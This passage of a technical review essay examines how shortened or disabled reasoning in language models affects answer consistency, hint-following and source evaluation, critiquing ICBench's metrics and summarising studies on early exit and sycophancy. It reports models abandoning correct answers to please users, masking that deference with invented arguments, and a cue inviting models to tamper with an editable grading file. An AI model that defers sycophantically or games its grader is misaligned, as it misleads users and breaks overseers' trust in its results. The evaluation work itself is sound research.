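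They also tested four changes to patient descriptions, such as removing gender or adding uncertain language, on three triage decisions and two Llama models, drawing ten answers per prompt. In 14 of the 24 combinations, changing the description altered the answers more than rerunning the same prompt did. ICBench makes roughly the same comparison. In 12 of those 14, the effect did not exceed that of a paraphrase. The two checks used different statistics, so the choice of comparison may not explain the whole drop from 14 to 2. Still, the result suggests correcting for randomness alone would leave many false findings.

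A paraphrase must change about as much text as the cue does, because larger edits can alter more answers. In the same study, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens altered 6% of one model's answers on whether a patient could manage at home, while those that changed 60% of the tokens altered 14%. For a cue in ICBench, a fair comparison would keep the story about internal notes and replace the hint with an irrelevant note of similar length.

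### When a response runs out of tokens

ICBench's prompted budget caps every response at the model's average length for the task, so hard questions may lose most or all of their answers while easier ones lose none.

In one example from Yang and colleagues, the model had to solve a system of logarithmic equations whose correct answer is 33, option B. Without a hint, it reached its token limit partway through the reasoning and gave no answer. With a hint that named option A, it wrote "The correct answer is B" and then explained its solution. The judge labelled the pair inconsistent because one response was incomplete.

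Yang and colleagues present this as a case where a cue leads the model to answer first and justify the answer afterwards. That may be true of the second response, but the model didn't follow the hint and answered correctly. There is also no earlier answer it could have changed from.

Subtraction helps only if responses run out of tokens equally often in both conditions. Suppose a model would always answer B if it could finish. On a hard question, none of its responses finish without the cue, but with the cue they are shorter and all finish. If the judge treats two unfinished responses as consistent, then w = 0 and b = 1. The difference is then as large as possible, even though the cue didn't change the answer the model would give if it could finish.

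A token limit can make thinking look more helpful than it is by cutting off responses before they reach an answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested a model on a question about getting to a car wash, where the tempting mistake is to walk and leave the car behind. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, thinking seemed to help, as the model committed to the wrong answer in 45% to 95% of responses, depending on the condition. But 35 thinking responses contained no answer, and the researchers read them and found that 31 had stopped mid-thought. When they repeated the thinking runs with a limit of 4,096 tokens, all 210 responses finished, the rate of wrong answers was 85% to 100%, and the apparent benefit disappeared.

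Discarding unfinished responses would create another bias, because the remaining ones come disproportionately from easier questions or shorter lines of reasoning. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) therefore treats the three outcomes in its title separately. When measuring consistency, this would mean reporting how often each condition produced an answer and how often the available answers differed.

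### A cleaner design

A better experiment would ask the same questions with full and shortened thinking, each under an ordinary prompt, a harmless paraphrase and a prompt with the cue or new framing. The experimenter would measure how much more the answers change under the cue or new framing than under the paraphrase, then compare this difference between the two lengths of thinking, question by question.

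For hints, the simplest measure is the rise in the share of answers that choose the hinted option, divided by the share that did not already choose it:

hint effect = (share with hint − share without) / (1 − share without)

The model that follows a hint in 30% of its responses is expected to score 30% on this measure, whether its accuracy is 90% or 60%. Unlike ICBench's score, this measure also shows the direction of the change. If each hint names a random wrong option, following it can't accidentally produce the right answer.

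A change of framing doesn't point to a particular answer, so its effect has to be measured as disagreement. The score is the disagreement between the two conditions minus the average disagreement within each. When a hint turned an even split into all A, this gives 0.5 − (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25, whereas subtracting only the disagreement without the change gives 0. With many samples, the score is zero only if the two conditions produce the same distribution of answers. In the original pens example, the disagreement among A, A, B and B is 0.667, so the score is 0.625 − (0.5 + 0.667) / 2 = 0.042, and the four answers per condition are weak evidence of any change. The experimenter should keep negative scores when averaging over questions.

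The sample should be large enough to give stable results. Potatmitis and Ramani (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, ran each system 30 times and found that the best method beat its closest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) used 100 responses per condition to measure how text inserted into a thinking trace changes the answer. But more responses to the same question do not make up for having too few questions. AIME has only 30 problems a year, and a result that depends on a few of them may not carry over to others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for the uncertainty of paired comparisons and for the number of questions needed to detect a given difference.

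An experimenter can check the whole procedure by comparing two batches of answers to the same prompt. The difference should average zero. Kaplan (2026) ran this check in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* for 40 combinations of model and settings, using questions about whether a model would seek resources or power that it didn't need. The two batches differed by 0.6 percentage points on average, and the 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. ICBench's score would fail this check with two answers per condition, because its expected value could be as high as 0.5.

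Kaplan also measured the noise from the scoring model by having it score 600 replies again. It gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and most of the total noise came from the tested models. More questions would therefore improve precision more than a better scoring model would. Multiple-choice mathematics doesn't require a scoring model, because software can compare the option letters.

Unfinished responses can distort the results, so Kaplan reports them separately and asks the model again up to three times. When he limits thinking, he sets a hard budget for that stage alone, so the model can still write its answer. ICBench caps the whole response, which can cut off the answer.

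Shortening a model's reasoning can also make changes in its answers harder to detect. With 30 questions in six wordings each, Kaplan could reliably detect a change of about 3 percentage points in Qwen3.5-9B's answers with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the answers varied more, so Kaplan could reliably detect only changes of 6.5 points or more. A study that uses the same number of questions for both modes could therefore miss an effect with shortened reasoning that it would have found with full reasoning. Halving the smallest detectable change requires four times as many questions.

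Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), which describes the method Kaplan adapted, treats two versions of a model as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely within a range too small to matter. It also tests the method on two changes already known to reduce quality. The method detected both and ranked them correctly, although the predicted losses were off by about a factor of two. A similar check for hints could use one so strong that almost any model would follow it. If the experiment didn't detect that hint's effect, its failure to detect the effect of a weaker one would mean little.

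## Do answers survive a change of framing or stopping point?

Small open models often change their answers when the same question is presented in a different setting or format, and on ICBench, shortening the thinking made this worse. Larger models are much more consistent, at least while they think. Answers can also change with the stopping point, sometimes from right to wrong when the same trace is cut later.

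### ICBench's scores with full thinking

The table gives the normalized inconsistency scores that Yang and colleagues measured with full thinking. The mathematics columns cover changes in environment (development or deployment), customer (free or paid) and format (open answer or multiple choice). The last column compares stated opinions with chosen actions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench | Opinion against action |
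|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.496 | 0.330 | 0.325 | 0.357 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.224 | 0.283 | 0.259 | 0.331 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.193 | 0.224 | 0.176 | 0.333 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.521 | 0.365 | 0.420 | 0.377 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.226 | 0.218 | 0.303 | 0.310 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.107 | 0.155 | 0.245 | 0.327 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.153 | 0.136 | 0.242 | 0.408 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.100 | 0.121 | 0.237 | 0.332 |

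On mathematics, larger models were generally more consistent, but for Qwen3 most of the improvement came by four billion parameters. On AIME 2024, the inconsistency score fell from 0.521 for the smallest model to 0.107 for Qwen3-4B, and was 0.100 for Qwen3-14B. OlympiadBench scores also changed little above four billion parameters. Some of the early drop may be an artefact of the scoring, since ICBench can overstate inconsistency in less accurate models.

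Model size made no clear difference to how well models' opinions matched their actions. All eight models scored between 0.310 and 0.408, and Qwen3-8B scored highest. Yang and colleagues suggest that adding parameters may not fix this kind of inconsistency.

Some of the measured inconsistency may come from the test itself. A model could answer that lying is wrong and still lie to protect a surprise party, and many people wouldn't call that a contradiction. The printed instructions for the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, define inconsistency for mathematics and for requests, but not for opinions, so it had no definition to apply when comparing an opinion with an action. Any extra mistakes in these harder comparisons would be counted as inconsistency.

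Some of the mathematics framings are also somewhat relevant. The free-user prompt tells the model to work "within the capabilities permitted to free users", while the paid-user prompt asks it to make full use of its abilities. A model that tries less hard for the free user is arguably following instructions. The development prompt likewise invites "unbounded reasoning, exploration, and creativity".

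The comparison of formats is better controlled, since both versions use the same short system prompt. Every model handled a change of format poorly, including the large ones that handled the other framings well.

### What shortening does to the scores

With Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the inconsistency score rose for every pair of framings under both NoThinking and the prompted budget. For the smallest and largest DeepSeek models, Yang and colleagues say only that the two methods tend to increase inconsistency. They chart the increases across framings but give no numbers for them in the text, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

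The prompted budget's cap on length is a particular problem when the question format changes, because the same cap applies to the open and multiple-choice versions. If the open version takes longer to solve, more of its answers will be missing.

There is little reasoning to remove on opinion questions, where Qwen3-8B's responses averaged just 544 tokens. An increase on these questions can't come from losing a long calculation, though it could come from losing a few sentences comparing the options.

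NoThinking has no such cap, so its results are less likely to come from unfinished answers. But if NoThinking made the models less accurate, the drop in accuracy alone could have raised their scores.

### Why the format may matter more without thinking

A list of options can partly replace reasoning. In the pens example, a model that has not worked out the price can still compare £6, £8, £18 and £24 and reject the ones that look wrong. Without the list, it has to produce £8 itself.

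Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested how question format affects Qwen3-32B with thinking turned off. They took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers from MMLU and MMLU-Pro and rewrote them in two ways. One version proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct, and the other removed the options.

| Format | Accuracy | Responses containing only an answer | Responses with visible reasoning |
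|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 78.9% | 62.5% | 36.9% |
| Multiple choice | 77.8% | 10.5% | 87.0% |
| Open answer | 52.6% | 0% | 90.1% |

The model was 25 points less accurate with open answers than with multiple choice, so it got at least a quarter of the questions right in one format and wrong in the other. The gap appeared even though the model wrote out some reasoning in nine out of ten open responses.

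The yes-or-no result looks as good as the multiple-choice one, but guessing is easier with only two answers. If the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, a score of 78.9% means it knows about 58% of the answers. The same calculation gives about 70% for multiple choice with four options, and 75% with ten. By this rough measure, the yes-or-no result is closer to the open result than to the multiple-choice one.

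Missing reasoning may not explain the whole gap, because answer options also show the model which units to use and how much to round. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five models on matched questions without varying their thinking. The models did 9.2 points better with multiple choice than with open answers on MMLU, but 4.8 points better with open answers on BBQ, a test of social bias. Format can therefore shift answers in either direction, even when the thinking is not shortened.

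Lei and colleagues did not repeat their rewriting test with thinking on, so it can't show how much thinking would have narrowed the gap. Another of their experiments gives a hint. They made four models with thinking off answer before any working by starting each response with "The answer is" and an opening bracket. Accuracy fell by 9 points on yes-or-no benchmarks, 18 on multiple-choice ones and 51 on open mathematics.

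These benchmarks contain different questions, and the scores ignore corrections the model made after its first answer. Still, if losing its working hurts the model's open answers far more than its multiple-choice ones, its answers to the two versions of the same question will disagree more often. This could explain much of ICBench's result for formats even if the model is no more sensitive to its setting.

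### Larger models and different wordings

ICBench's largest model has 14 billion parameters, but Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models, including several much larger ones, on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Each model received three prompts: a minimal one, one that cast it as an expert and prescribed a method, and one that asked for only the letter of the answer. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. No model's accuracy differed significantly between prompts, and shuffling the options made no meaningful difference either.

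When a model gets nearly every question right with both prompts, few of its answers can have changed. If GPT-5 gets 1.2% of questions wrong with one prompt and 1.4% wrong with another, at most 2.6% of its answers can differ. The smallest model, a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, scored 56.7% and 57.9% with the same two prompts, so up to 85% of its answers could have changed. Ku showed that accuracy was equivalent across prompts to within two percentage points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, but could not show this for the two small distilled models.

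Thinking was on in all of these tests. When Ku turned it off in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, accuracy fell by up to 8 points. Lower accuracy allows more inconsistency, but Ku did not compare the prompts again with thinking off.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested whether models gave the same verdict when a scenario was reworded, with thinking on and off. Five commercial and open models gave yes-or-no verdicts on 100 moral scenarios, which included ten pairs of paraphrases. In both modes, every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave matching verdicts on all ten pairs with thinking off and on nine with thinking on.

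Thinking seemed to help more when the scenarios differed in a person's race, age or other characteristics. Without thinking, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave conflicting verdicts on three of ten groups of such scenarios, and GPT-5.5 did so on two. With thinking, each model did so on one. Chance could easily explain differences this small.

Turning thinking on also changed the majority verdict on 9% of scenarios for Qwen3.5-397B and 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1, but only 1% for Claude and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude's stability is weak evidence about the value of thinking, however, because it used an average of just 33 reasoning tokens per scenario, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

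Thinking may make models more sensitive to some framings. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tests how four models evaluate sources, and finds that the way a source presents its methods affects their evaluations with thinking on or off. The effect was larger with thinking for Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and Qwen. Neither mode helped the models notice impossible statistics.

These comparisons suggest that thinking doesn't reliably reduce sensitivity to framing. They all use the models' own thinking settings, so they don't test what happens when someone cuts a trace short.

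### When more thinking loses a right answer

The methods in the early-exit audit often stopped the same trace at different points, which let Nguyen and colleagues check whether a right answer stayed right with further thinking. For each right answer, they calculated the share of other methods' later answers in the same trace that were wrong. They call the average of these shares the continuation error rate. The table gives this rate for six of the eight benchmarks.

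| Benchmark | Gemma 4 E4B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 9.63% | 0.83% | 3.97% | 3.99% | 1.40% |
| MATH500 | 5.22% | 3.62% | 2.94% | 3.74% | 1.57% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 19.46% | 13.33% | 6.10% | 5.95% | 17.34% |
| LiveCodeBench | 8.60% | 9.66% | 9.26% | 8.28% | 17.90% |
| TruthfulQA | 12.48% | 10.05% | 16.87% | 12.96% | 13.11% |
| HaluEval | 3.13% | 6.57% | 6.80% | 4.97% | 20.59% |

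Right answers survived best on mathematics. The highest rate, 20.59%, came from R1-Qwen3-8B on the yes-or-no judgements of HaluEval.

Caldarella and colleagues found that models lose right answers more often on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones. The audit seems to conflict with this, because its mathematics benchmarks are free-form and have some of the lowest loss rates. The two studies measure losses differently and mostly test different kinds of model, but the contrast suggests that subject matters at least as much as format.

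The continuation error rate also includes errors due to chance. If a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly at every point in a trace, its later answers will be wrong 10% of the time even though the extra thinking did no harm.

### Random stopping points

To separate real losses from chance, Nguyen and colleagues chose stopping points at random and generated eight answers from each. They used all the AIME 2026 problems and between 128 and 196 questions from each of four other benchmarks, on a selection of the models. For each trace they calculated the size of its reversals:

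A = average of max(0, pₐ − p_b) over all pairs of stopping points with a before b

Here pₐ is the share of right answers at point a. Suppose a trace has four stopping points, with 2, 8, 8 and 4 right answers out of 8. The shares are 0.25, 1, 1 and 0.5. The share drops by 0.5 in two of the six pairs, so A is (0.5 + 0.5)/6, or about 0.17.

Some drops would occur by chance even if thinking never did harm. To estimate how many, Nguyen and colleagues fitted the closest sequence of probabilities that never falls, which in this example is 0.25, 0.83, 0.83 and 0.83. They then simulated new answers from the fitted sequence. Chance alone would give an A of about 0.04, which leaves an excess of 0.13, or 13 percentage points.

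Across the tests, the excess averaged 1.169 points and reached 3.56 points for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA. The excess is the average size of a drop over all pairs of stopping points, not the share of answers the model lost. An average of 1.3 points could come from one trace in ten that looks like the example and nine that have no excess. Overall, accuracy still rose with more thinking.

Even this small excess may be an overestimate. If a model's true chance of being right stays flat, random variation will still make the fitted sequence rise in places. A rising sequence produces fewer drops than a flat one, so the simulation underestimates how many drops chance would cause.

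But some reversals are clearly real. On one TruthfulQA question, gpt-oss-20b first labeled both A and B correct. It then raised a possible exception involving trade secrets, expressed doubt about A, and finally chose B. Its accuracy fell at that point in the trace and did not recover at any later stopping point.

Caldarella and colleagues found much larger losses when they forced an answer after every step. Qwen3, one of the text-only models they tested, reached the right answer and then lost it on 22.1% of GPQA questions and 33.3% of AIME 2025 problems. Stopping each trace at its first right answer would have raised its AIME accuracy from 58.3% to 91.7%.

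Those figures count a trace as having reached the solution if the model gave the right answer at even one step. An average AIME trace had about 370 steps, so the model had many chances to be right. It is unlikely to guess correctly by luck, because the answer can be any whole number up to 999, but a trace may mention the right number among several candidates before the model has a good reason to prefer it.

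To find what caused the losses, Caldarella and colleagues had another model classify 4,842 cases, mostly from questions with images. Calculation errors were never the main cause for any model on any benchmark. In one question about a food web, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared. It later changed its answer to herring, even though, by its own explanation, herring would increase.

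Thinking also has mixed effects on commercial models. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, thinking raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 26.7 points on questions about social intent but lowered it in several other categories.

### When an answer only looks settled

Rules such as DynaSor assume that an answer which has stopped changing is ready to use. Nguyen and colleagues describe three ways in which a stopping rule can fail, which they call exit traps:

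- **Exiting too early:** the model has not yet reached a reliable answer.
- **Reasoning collapse:** the model had a right answer, but lost it before the rule stopped the trace and never recovered it.
- **Noise:** the forced answer keeps switching between right and wrong, at least ten times within 32 consecutive stopping points.

Most methods, including DynaSor, failed most often by exiting too early. The cut-off for noise is a practical choice, since the number of noisy traces changed smoothly as the cut-off varied.

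Noise is a particular problem for rules based on agreement, because answers will eventually match by chance. If each trial answer were equally likely to be £8 or £24, independently of the others, three matching answers in a row would take seven trials on average. Ten in a row would take 1,023, so a long run is much better evidence that the answer has settled.

An answer that has stopped changing can still be wrong, and waiting for many matching answers delays stopping. The audit included a method called Answer Convergence, which requires ten matching answers at intervals of 128 tokens and so can't stop before 1,280 tokens. On mathematics and science, its accuracy was still 8 points below full thinking with gpt-oss-20b and 15 points below with Qwen3.5-4B. Further thinking would have corrected some of the answers it stopped on.

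The answer written in the trace can also be a misleading guide to the forced answer. Nguyen and colleagues closely examined 40 traces, using annotations that GPT-6 Astra drafted and people checked. In the noisy traces, they looked at 56 points where the forced answer changed between right and wrong. At 23 of these (41%), the written answer stayed the same. They saw only two explicit switches from one written answer to another, both in the same trace. Of 14 traces that collapsed, four visibly moved away from an earlier answer, seven kept it and three were unclear.

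The pens example shows how this could happen. Suppose the trace has reached "So £8" and continues with "Wait, is £2 the price of one pen?" The written candidate is still £8. If the software stops the trace after "So £8", the model will probably answer £8, but if it stops after the question, the model may change its answer to £24. Every forced answer also involves some randomness, which may be the only reason for a few of the 23 cases.

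A stopping rule based on the latest conclusion in a trace could end the reasoning at a point where the model's answer would differ from that conclusion. Trial answers are a better basis for stopping because they test which answer the model would give at that point. However, the final answer is sampled again, so it can differ from the trial answer that triggered the stop.

Caldarella and colleagues tested an agreement rule on models that reason about images. The rule stopped a trace once the forced answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. The last column below is the sum of the first two and shows the share of traces that reached a right answer at some point.

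| Stopping rule | Final answer right | Right answer reached, then lost | Right at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full thinking | 66.5% | 10.1% | 76.6% |
| Same answer for 5 steps | 64.3% | 18.4% | 82.7% |
| Same answer for 2 steps | 63.2% | 14.1% | 77.3% |

Stopping on agreement lowered accuracy slightly and appeared to make the model lose right answers more often, but the evidence for the second effect is weak. A shortened trace can't contain a right answer that is missing from the full one, so the last column should never rise when the thinking gets shorter. It does rise, so the rows can't describe the same traces scored in the same way. That difference may explain the apparent increase in lost answers.

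### Answers that change direction

The stopping point can change a model's response even when a question has no single correct answer. "Some of the pens are blue" is logically true even if every pen is blue, but a listener may conclude that not all of them are. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) examines how often Qwen3 models draw that conclusion after different amounts of thinking.

With 128 thinking tokens, they drew it 37.2 percentage points more often than with no thinking. The rate then fell, but it didn't drop below the no-thinking level until after 512 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, it was 21.8 points below that level. Full-length thinking also lowered the rate, and this held for two ways of stopping the thinking and for a version of the question without yes-or-no answers.

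A hard budget of 128 tokens would therefore shift these models' answers in the opposite direction from full thinking. If a researcher compared no thinking with a budget slightly above 512 tokens, they might find almost no difference and conclude that the answer was stable, even though it had risen and fallen in between.

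## Does the model still resist hints and shortcuts?

Small open models change their answers in response to a hint more often when they skip the thinking stage, and reasoning usually helps a model keep its answer when someone suggests a wrong one. But reasoning does little to protect a model against evidence that only looks rigorous, and more reasoning can make a model slightly more likely to exploit a flaw in how its work is graded.

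### What ICBench counts as a mismatch

ICBench counts any change of answer under a cue as a mismatch between the model's training objective and its behaviour. Yang and colleagues sort the eight cues into two groups. Five invite sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. They use a suggested answer, the majority's choice or a reassurance that the model was right when it chose A before. The other three suggest a shortcut, using a run of earlier A's, three solved examples whose answer is A, or an editable grading file.

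These are the normalized inconsistency scores with full thinking, averaged over the cues:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.482 | 0.396 | 0.279 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.358 | 0.273 | 0.208 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.177 | 0.252 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.446 | 0.377 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.252 | 0.356 | 0.176 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.171 | 0.203 | 0.358 |
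| Qwen3-8B | 0.144 | 0.214 | 0.117 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.132 | 0.177 | 0.140 |

Larger models generally changed their answers less. The exception was Qwen3-4B, which had the highest score of all eight models on OlympiadBench. Yang and colleagues suggest that a medium-sized model may recognise its own uncertainty on hard problems and so use the hint more. That is possible, but Qwen3-4B scored close to Qwen3-8B on the other two benchmarks.

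The solved examples had the strongest effect, with scores above 0.35 for the smallest model in each family, and the grading file had the weakest effect. For the two largest Qwen3 models, most cues scored below 0.15, and the grading file and the reassurance scored about 0.05.

The length and format of the cues may explain part of this ranking. Most cues are a sentence or two long, while the solved examples are three complete problems with their options, and longer additions to a prompt tend to change more answers whatever they contain. Each example also ends with "Answer: A" and shows no working. A model that copies this format will skip its own working too, which would do the most harm under NoThinking, where the model reasons only in the answering stage.

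The low score for the grading-file cue is weak evidence about cheating. The model has no tools in this test, so it can't edit anything, and the cue doesn't name an answer. The judge model checks only whether the chosen option changed, so a response that included a plan to edit the file but chose the same option as before would count as consistent. Yang and colleagues suspect that small models have not learned to tamper with their own tests, but the score would also be low if the cue were irrelevant to the mathematics.

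### What happens without the thinking stage

For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the score rose for every cue under both NoThinking and the prompted budget, and it nearly doubled under NoThinking. With shortened reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored higher than Qwen3-4B, although its average over the three benchmarks was lower with full thinking (0.158 against 0.244). If both comparisons average the same benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's score rose by much more.

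Yang and colleagues offer "lazy thinking" as an explanation. When a stronger model can reason only briefly, it might rely on the hint or on a shallow pattern such as always choosing A. But the stronger model also starts with higher accuracy, so its accuracy can fall further. Qwen3-8B lost more than half of its accuracy on AIME 2024 when Wang and colleagues turned thinking off.

Lower accuracy can raise ICBench's score even if a cue has no effect. With very few answers per condition, this bias could exceed 0.16, which is the increase when a score of 0.16 doubles. Without knowing how many answers Yang and colleagues drew, readers can't tell whether the bias explains all of the increase or hardly any of it.

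### Does a changed answer violate the objective?

ICBench infers the training objective from what developers presumably want, without examining the objective itself. Yang and colleagues themselves report that all eight models learned from text written by a larger teacher model, so their literal objective in that stage of training was to imitate the teacher. If the teacher sometimes defers to a hint, a student model that does the same is meeting that objective.

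The score also counts answer changes that don't follow the hint, such as Qwen3-0.6B's switch to C after a hint towards A.

Following a hint can raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether the hint is right, and ICBench treats the two changes alike. Suppose a model is 60% accurate without a hint and takes a hint towards A in 30% of its responses. Its accuracy falls to 42% on questions where A is wrong and rises to 72% on questions where A is right.

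Following a hint can also be reasonable, and the cue prompt lets the model decide whether to do so. In the pens example, suppose the hint is that a top student chose A (£6). The student is right 80% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. The table shows how much confidence a model should have in each answer if it updates correctly.

| | Before the hint | After the hint |
|---|---|---|
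| Little thinking | B 40%, the others 20% each | A 75%, B about 13% |
| Full thinking | B 97%, the others 1% each | A about 11%, B about 87% |

The same hint should change the answer in the first row but not in the second. Shortening the thinking could therefore make a model follow more hints because it has less information about the answer, without increasing its tendency to please or to cheat. The hints in ICBench are poor because they favour A whatever the correct answer is, but the model can't detect this from a single question.

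The result may be just as bad for an operator, because a user with a wrong idea still gets it confirmed. But the remedy would differ. A model that defers because it hasn't worked out the answer needs enough reasoning to solve the problem, whereas sycophantic deference might persist however long the model reasons.

### Sycophancy with and without reasoning

In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured hint-following more directly. They gave six models about 3,000 questions with a correct answer and another 3,000 without one, such as moral dilemmas. The prompt asked for either a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning. Some prompts added the user's guess ("I think the answer might be"), and others added a suggestion attributed to a Stanford professor.

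For questions with a correct answer, the hint always named a wrong option that the model had not originally chosen. Only a switch to that option counted as sycophancy, which avoids two of ICBench's problems. The table shows how often models abandoned a correct answer.

| Model | User's guess, direct answer | User's guess, with reasoning | Professor, direct answer | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
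| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in five of the six models, often by more than half. It increased sycophancy in the sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for both kinds of hint, so reasoning doesn't always reduce sycophancy, even in a capable model.

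Models were also easier to sway when their original answer was wrong, in 23 of the 24 combinations of model, hint and prompt. This is what one would expect if models defer more when they know less. Feng and colleagues conclude that reasoning protects correct answers more than wrong ones, but their results don't clearly support this. Among the five models that reasoning helped, it reduced sycophancy by more percentage points on wrong answers than on correct ones in seven of ten comparisons.

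Most of these models are older and have no thinking stage. The one reasoning model, o3-mini, thinks before it answers in both conditions. The study therefore tests the effect of visible working rather than of a thinking trace. Among training-free ways to shorten reasoning, NoThinking still lets the model write out a solution, so it may keep some of the protection shown in the table. A hard budget that inserts "Final Answer:" prevents further working, so it is closer to the direct-answer condition.

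Reasoning sometimes made sycophancy harder to spot. When a model reached the suggested answer on a question with a correct answer, it most often switched to that answer suddenly, after reasoning that supported a different answer or none. Other responses contained wrong calculations or invented facts. On questions of opinion, models typically listed the advantages of the suggested option and ignored its drawbacks.

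Feng and colleagues describe these arguments as a way of masking sycophancy. The sudden switches fit that description, since nothing in the argument leads to the conclusion. The calculation errors are weaker evidence, because any response that reaches a wrong answer is likely to contain a mistake. Showing that the hint caused the errors would require comparing them with those the same model makes without a hint.

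### What if the reasoning stops partway?

Feng and colleagues also tracked how three open models' preferences developed as they reasoned. They divided each response into ten equal parts and estimated from the model's internal activity how strongly it favoured its original answer over the suggested one:

ΔL = score of the original answer − score of the suggested answer

These scores are logits, the numbers a model converts into probabilities for its next token. A positive ΔL means the model favours its original answer. When a model followed the hint in its direct answer but resisted it after reasoning, ΔL moved gradually from the suggested answer towards the original one. When reasoning introduced the sycophancy, ΔL moved the other way.

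An early exit would therefore lose some corrections and prevent some capitulations. Since reasoning helped in most of the models, it would probably lose more corrections than it prevented capitulations. However, Feng and colleagues sorted the responses by their final answers before plotting them, so a group of corrected answers had to end up on the original side. The gradual movement is still informative, because a model could have switched answers in one step instead.

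The instruction to reason may help by itself. Before the models had written any reasoning, ΔL was already higher when they were told to reason than when they were told to answer directly. If this reflects a real change in how the model treats the hint, some of the benefit might remain even if the reasoning is cut very early. But a model about to explain its answer is unlikely to write an option letter next, so its scores for the letters then may be only weakly related to its eventual answer.

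Longer reasoning does not reliably mean less sycophancy. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five reasoning models on questions about images while users pressed them to change their answers. Reasoning length correlated only weakly with sycophancy in the answer, positively for some models and negatively for others. Hard questions could both lengthen the reasoning and make a model easier to sway, so the correlation doesn't show how shortening the reasoning on the same question would affect sycophancy.

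In the same study, replacing the model's reasoning under pressure with reasoning it had produced without pressure reversed most of the sycophantic answers on a reasoning-heavy task, so the content of the reasoning clearly mattered there. A short trace that works through the problem independently could protect an answer better than a long one that starts from the user's claim.

### Sources that only look rigorous

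A hint can also come with supporting evidence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, models read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of, for example, the share of customers a company keeps. In some versions, one source described a sound method but reported an impossible result, such as a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 accounts. A sample that size would give about 73.3% to 76.7%.

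The study calculates how much weight the model gives that source:

weight = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (source's estimate − average of the other sources)

If the source gives 50%, the others average 80% and the model answers 65%, the source's weight is 0.5. A model that detects the impossible interval should give that source less weight than it would give a source with a valid interval.

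One study tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. In both modes, the weights the models gave to sources with impossible and valid statistics differed by no more than 0.03. In another experiment in the study, the gap was 0.08 for Sonnet with thinking on, but Sonnet still gave the source with impossible statistics almost nine-tenths as much weight as the valid one.

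When asked to review the retention claim by itself, all three Claude models identified the impossible interval every time, and Qwen did so 95% of the time. In the chat, the models questioned it in only 15% to 29% of their thinking traces, and when they did, they still endorsed the source in about half to three-quarters of cases. Sonnet called one such interval suspicious but still gave the analyst's estimate significant weight.

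Thinking did help in one respect, as Qwen gave 0.14 less weight to a claim with no method or statistics when thinking was on. The weight it gave to a well-presented claim did not change. Thinking seems to have made Qwen more sceptical of unsupported assertions, which resemble ICBench's hints, but not of bad numbers in a professional format.

A detailed checklist, which included checking whether the reported precision fitted the sample size, worked better than general advice to think critically. With the checklist, Opus gave a weight of 0.28 to impossible statistics and 0.50 to valid ones, and Sonnet gave 0.19 and 0.42. The study presents this as blanket scepticism because trust in valid statistics fell too. But the difference between the two weights rose to more than 0.2 for both models, from almost nothing for Opus and a small amount for Sonnet. The checklist did not help Haiku or Qwen in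 this way, and an operator would have to know in advance what kind of flaw to look for.

### Shortcuts at different effort levels

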